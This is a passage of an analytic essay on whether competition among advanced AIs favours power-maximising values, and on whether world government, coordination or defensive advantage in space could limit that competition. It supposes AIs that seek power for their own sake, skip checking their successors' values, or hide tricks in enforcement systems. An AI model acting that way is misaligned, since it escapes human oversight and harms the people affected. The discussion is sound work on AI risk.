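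It is unclear whether anyone will have such a rival. When an audience member questioned the argument, Carlsmith conceded that it is slightly unfair to search through all possible values for ones that would beat good values. Many AIs with bad values would have rules or dependants of their own. But he also thinks competition pushes agents towards power-maximising values, because an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may gather more of it.

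This pressure would be weak if the strategy-stealing assumption were nearly true. A patient AI, which plans to spend its power later, already seeks as much as it can get, so wanting power for its own sake would add little. An AI that wants power for its own sake has an advantage only when gaining more would destroy something the patient AI was saving or break a rule the patient AI cares about.

Carlsmith gives several other examples. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or exploitation, which would deter an AI that objected to them but not one that had never considered them. It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt some values than others.

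Another example is an AI that doesn't care what its successors want, so it can skip checking them. Suppose this AI trains a successor every 10 days while a careful rival takes 11, and each successor doubles its lineage's resources. After 330 days the careless lineage has doubled 33 times and the careful one 30 times, so the careless one is eight times as large. The careful AI can't postpone its checks, because if its successors lose the value now, they will have no reason to act on it later.

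### Whether defence is easier than attack

Waiting also works only if an AI can hold on to what it has gathered. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. Because everything is far apart and expensive to reach quickly, whoever arrived first could protect a region with a small part of its resources. The commenter estimates that doing nothing about power maximisers would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value:

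0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100% = 20%

This assumes that power maximisers would destroy everything if attack were easier and nothing if it were not. The 80% is the commenter's judgement, not the result of a model. The commenter also warns of two other dangers that might destroy about as much. One is a rush to launch probes, which would disadvantage people who wanted to think first. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space would fall into a lower-energy state and destroy whatever was there. If this is possible, someone with few resources might be able to start it.

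Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a more specific reason why defenders might be safe. A civilisation that could turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources rather than let an invader take them. The invader would then recover none of the resources it used in the attack. This should deter a rival that wants resources, but not one with other goals, such as getting rid of competitors.

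Sandberg also shows why burning ever more resources brings little extra speed. If a civilisation builds probes from a fraction *f* of its resources and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes' speed is:

speed ÷ speed of light = √(1 − f²)

Using half its resources as fuel gets its probes to 87% of the speed of light. Using 90% gets them to 99.5%, which is only about 15% faster, and leaves material for a fifth as many probes. Dust and radiation may keep the probes below these speeds anyway. He concludes that settling space quickly doesn't have to waste much, partly because probes that travel very far need few stops, which gives selection fewer generations to act on than in Hanson's model.

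But another of Sandberg's results shows how small disadvantages could be more dangerous. If two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can reach every destination first by sending faster probes. This holds until both reach the highest speed their probes can survive. A friendly lineage might therefore lose very little by carrying Shulman's extra instruction into space, but could lose every destination if it had slightly fewer resources at launch. Protecting humans, checking successors and refusing to lie would all slow it down before then.

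The advantage of defence in space also does little to protect people on Earth, who share one planet with every AI that people have built. A rival could attack them with a plague without crossing a great distance.

### Ways to limit competition

If an AI can't postpone acting on a value, people could try to reduce the competition that threatens it. The simplest way is to have a single winner. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency would be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external. A world government could be a singleton, and so could an AI that nobody could challenge.

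Assadi treats world government as one of three conditions that could prevent what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered the hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that humanity should farm.

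| Condition | How it could prevent this | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | It bans practices that help competitors but that people do not want | None that covered the whole world | It might never form, or might not last |
| Strong coordination | Rivals agree not to use such practices | Countries that limited chemicals damaging the ozone layer | Some might cheat |
| Strong defensive advantage | Each group can ignore its rivals | Hunter-gatherers on remote islands before ships could reach them | New technology might favour attackers |

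A world government could form by agreement or by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world economic output from about 1% to about 15%. If AI caused a similar jump in a country that already had about 15%, as China and the United States each do, that country might reach 95% and be able to conquer the rest of the world. But several countries could also grow faster together, leaving the balance of power unchanged. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the future.

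Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They checked on one another, so they needed no outside authority. AIs might do something similar by jointly building a robot to enforce their agreements, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a trick in it. In a 2015 contest, programmers competed to write software for nuclear inspections that looked correct but would accept fake warheads. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real weapon.

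Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. He assumes that it is unavoidable without any of them, which gives:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get the minimum below 1%, they would have to be about 79% confident of each condition, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The true probability could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might have the power to stop harmful competition and not use it. (These figures assume that humanity doesn't become extinct or lose control to AI first.)

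The conditions also protect different values. A world government could help the humans alive now by making it illegal to harm people or to build AIs that would harm them. Defensive advantage mainly helps an AI that has already won territory and wants to start using its resources for what it values. An agreement against deception could remove the disadvantage of being honest, but only if the parties could catch liars.

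### The dangers of control

A singleton would preserve whatever values it had. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. But if the singleton were an AI whose training had accidentally made it curious only about things that already exist, nobody else could replace or correct it.

Carlsmith also worries about less extreme control. To stop power maximisers, a government might forbid people to create certain kinds of minds, or limit reproduction, space settlement and the building of weapons. He compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Such a government could become tyrannical or incompetent, or act like a guild that keeps out newcomers, so that people stopped learning and trying new things. Carlsmith still concludes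 that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least from power maximisers.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad competition would be. Suppose good control would lead to a future worth 100, bad control to one worth 0, and unlimited competition to one worth *V*. If the chance of good control is *p*, control is the better choice only if:

100 × p > V

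Someone who accepts the commenter's estimate that power maximisers would destroy 20% of the value should set V at 80, and so should want control only if it has more than an 80% chance of going well. Someone who expects competition to leave a future worth only 10 should accept control with a 15% chance of going well. Two people who see the same risk of tyranny can therefore disagree about a world government because they expect different outcomes from competition.

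Narrower restrictions would be less dangerous, and one member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing all values except power-maximising ones. But people can't yet reliably identify an AI's values, so they would have to judge it by its behaviour. An AI following Shulman's plan would gather resources as aggressively as a power maximiser until it stopped. The better it competed, the harder it would be to recognise as friendly. Temporary restrictions would also be less dangerous, but values that survived only because of the restrictions could erode once they ended, as in Lo and Zhao's simulations.

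Hanson now objects to strong control for another reason. He thinks competition keeps cultures working, and that customs drift in harmful directions when competition is too weak to weed out bad ones. He thinks this has probably happened throughout the industrial era in areas of life that capitalism does not run and where pressure to conform is strong. In his view, today's shared values are changing too fast to justify a world government to protect them. On this view, anyone who wants to preserve something unusual about modern civilisation, such as open inquiry, should make it part of a way of life that competes well.

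Restricting rivals would do nothing to stop a society's own values from drifting. But Hanson's evidence of such drift comes from human cultures, which have to teach their values to each new generation. Assadi points out that AIs need not age or die, could protect stored values with error correction, and might be able to restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals changed. A society run by AIs might therefore keep its values even without competition, whether or not those values were good.

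Hanson's advice could work for open inquiry, because a society that investigates freely is likely to invent useful things. An interest in humans would be harder to preserve this way once AIs no longer needed people, because a rival could copy everything about a successful society except that interest.
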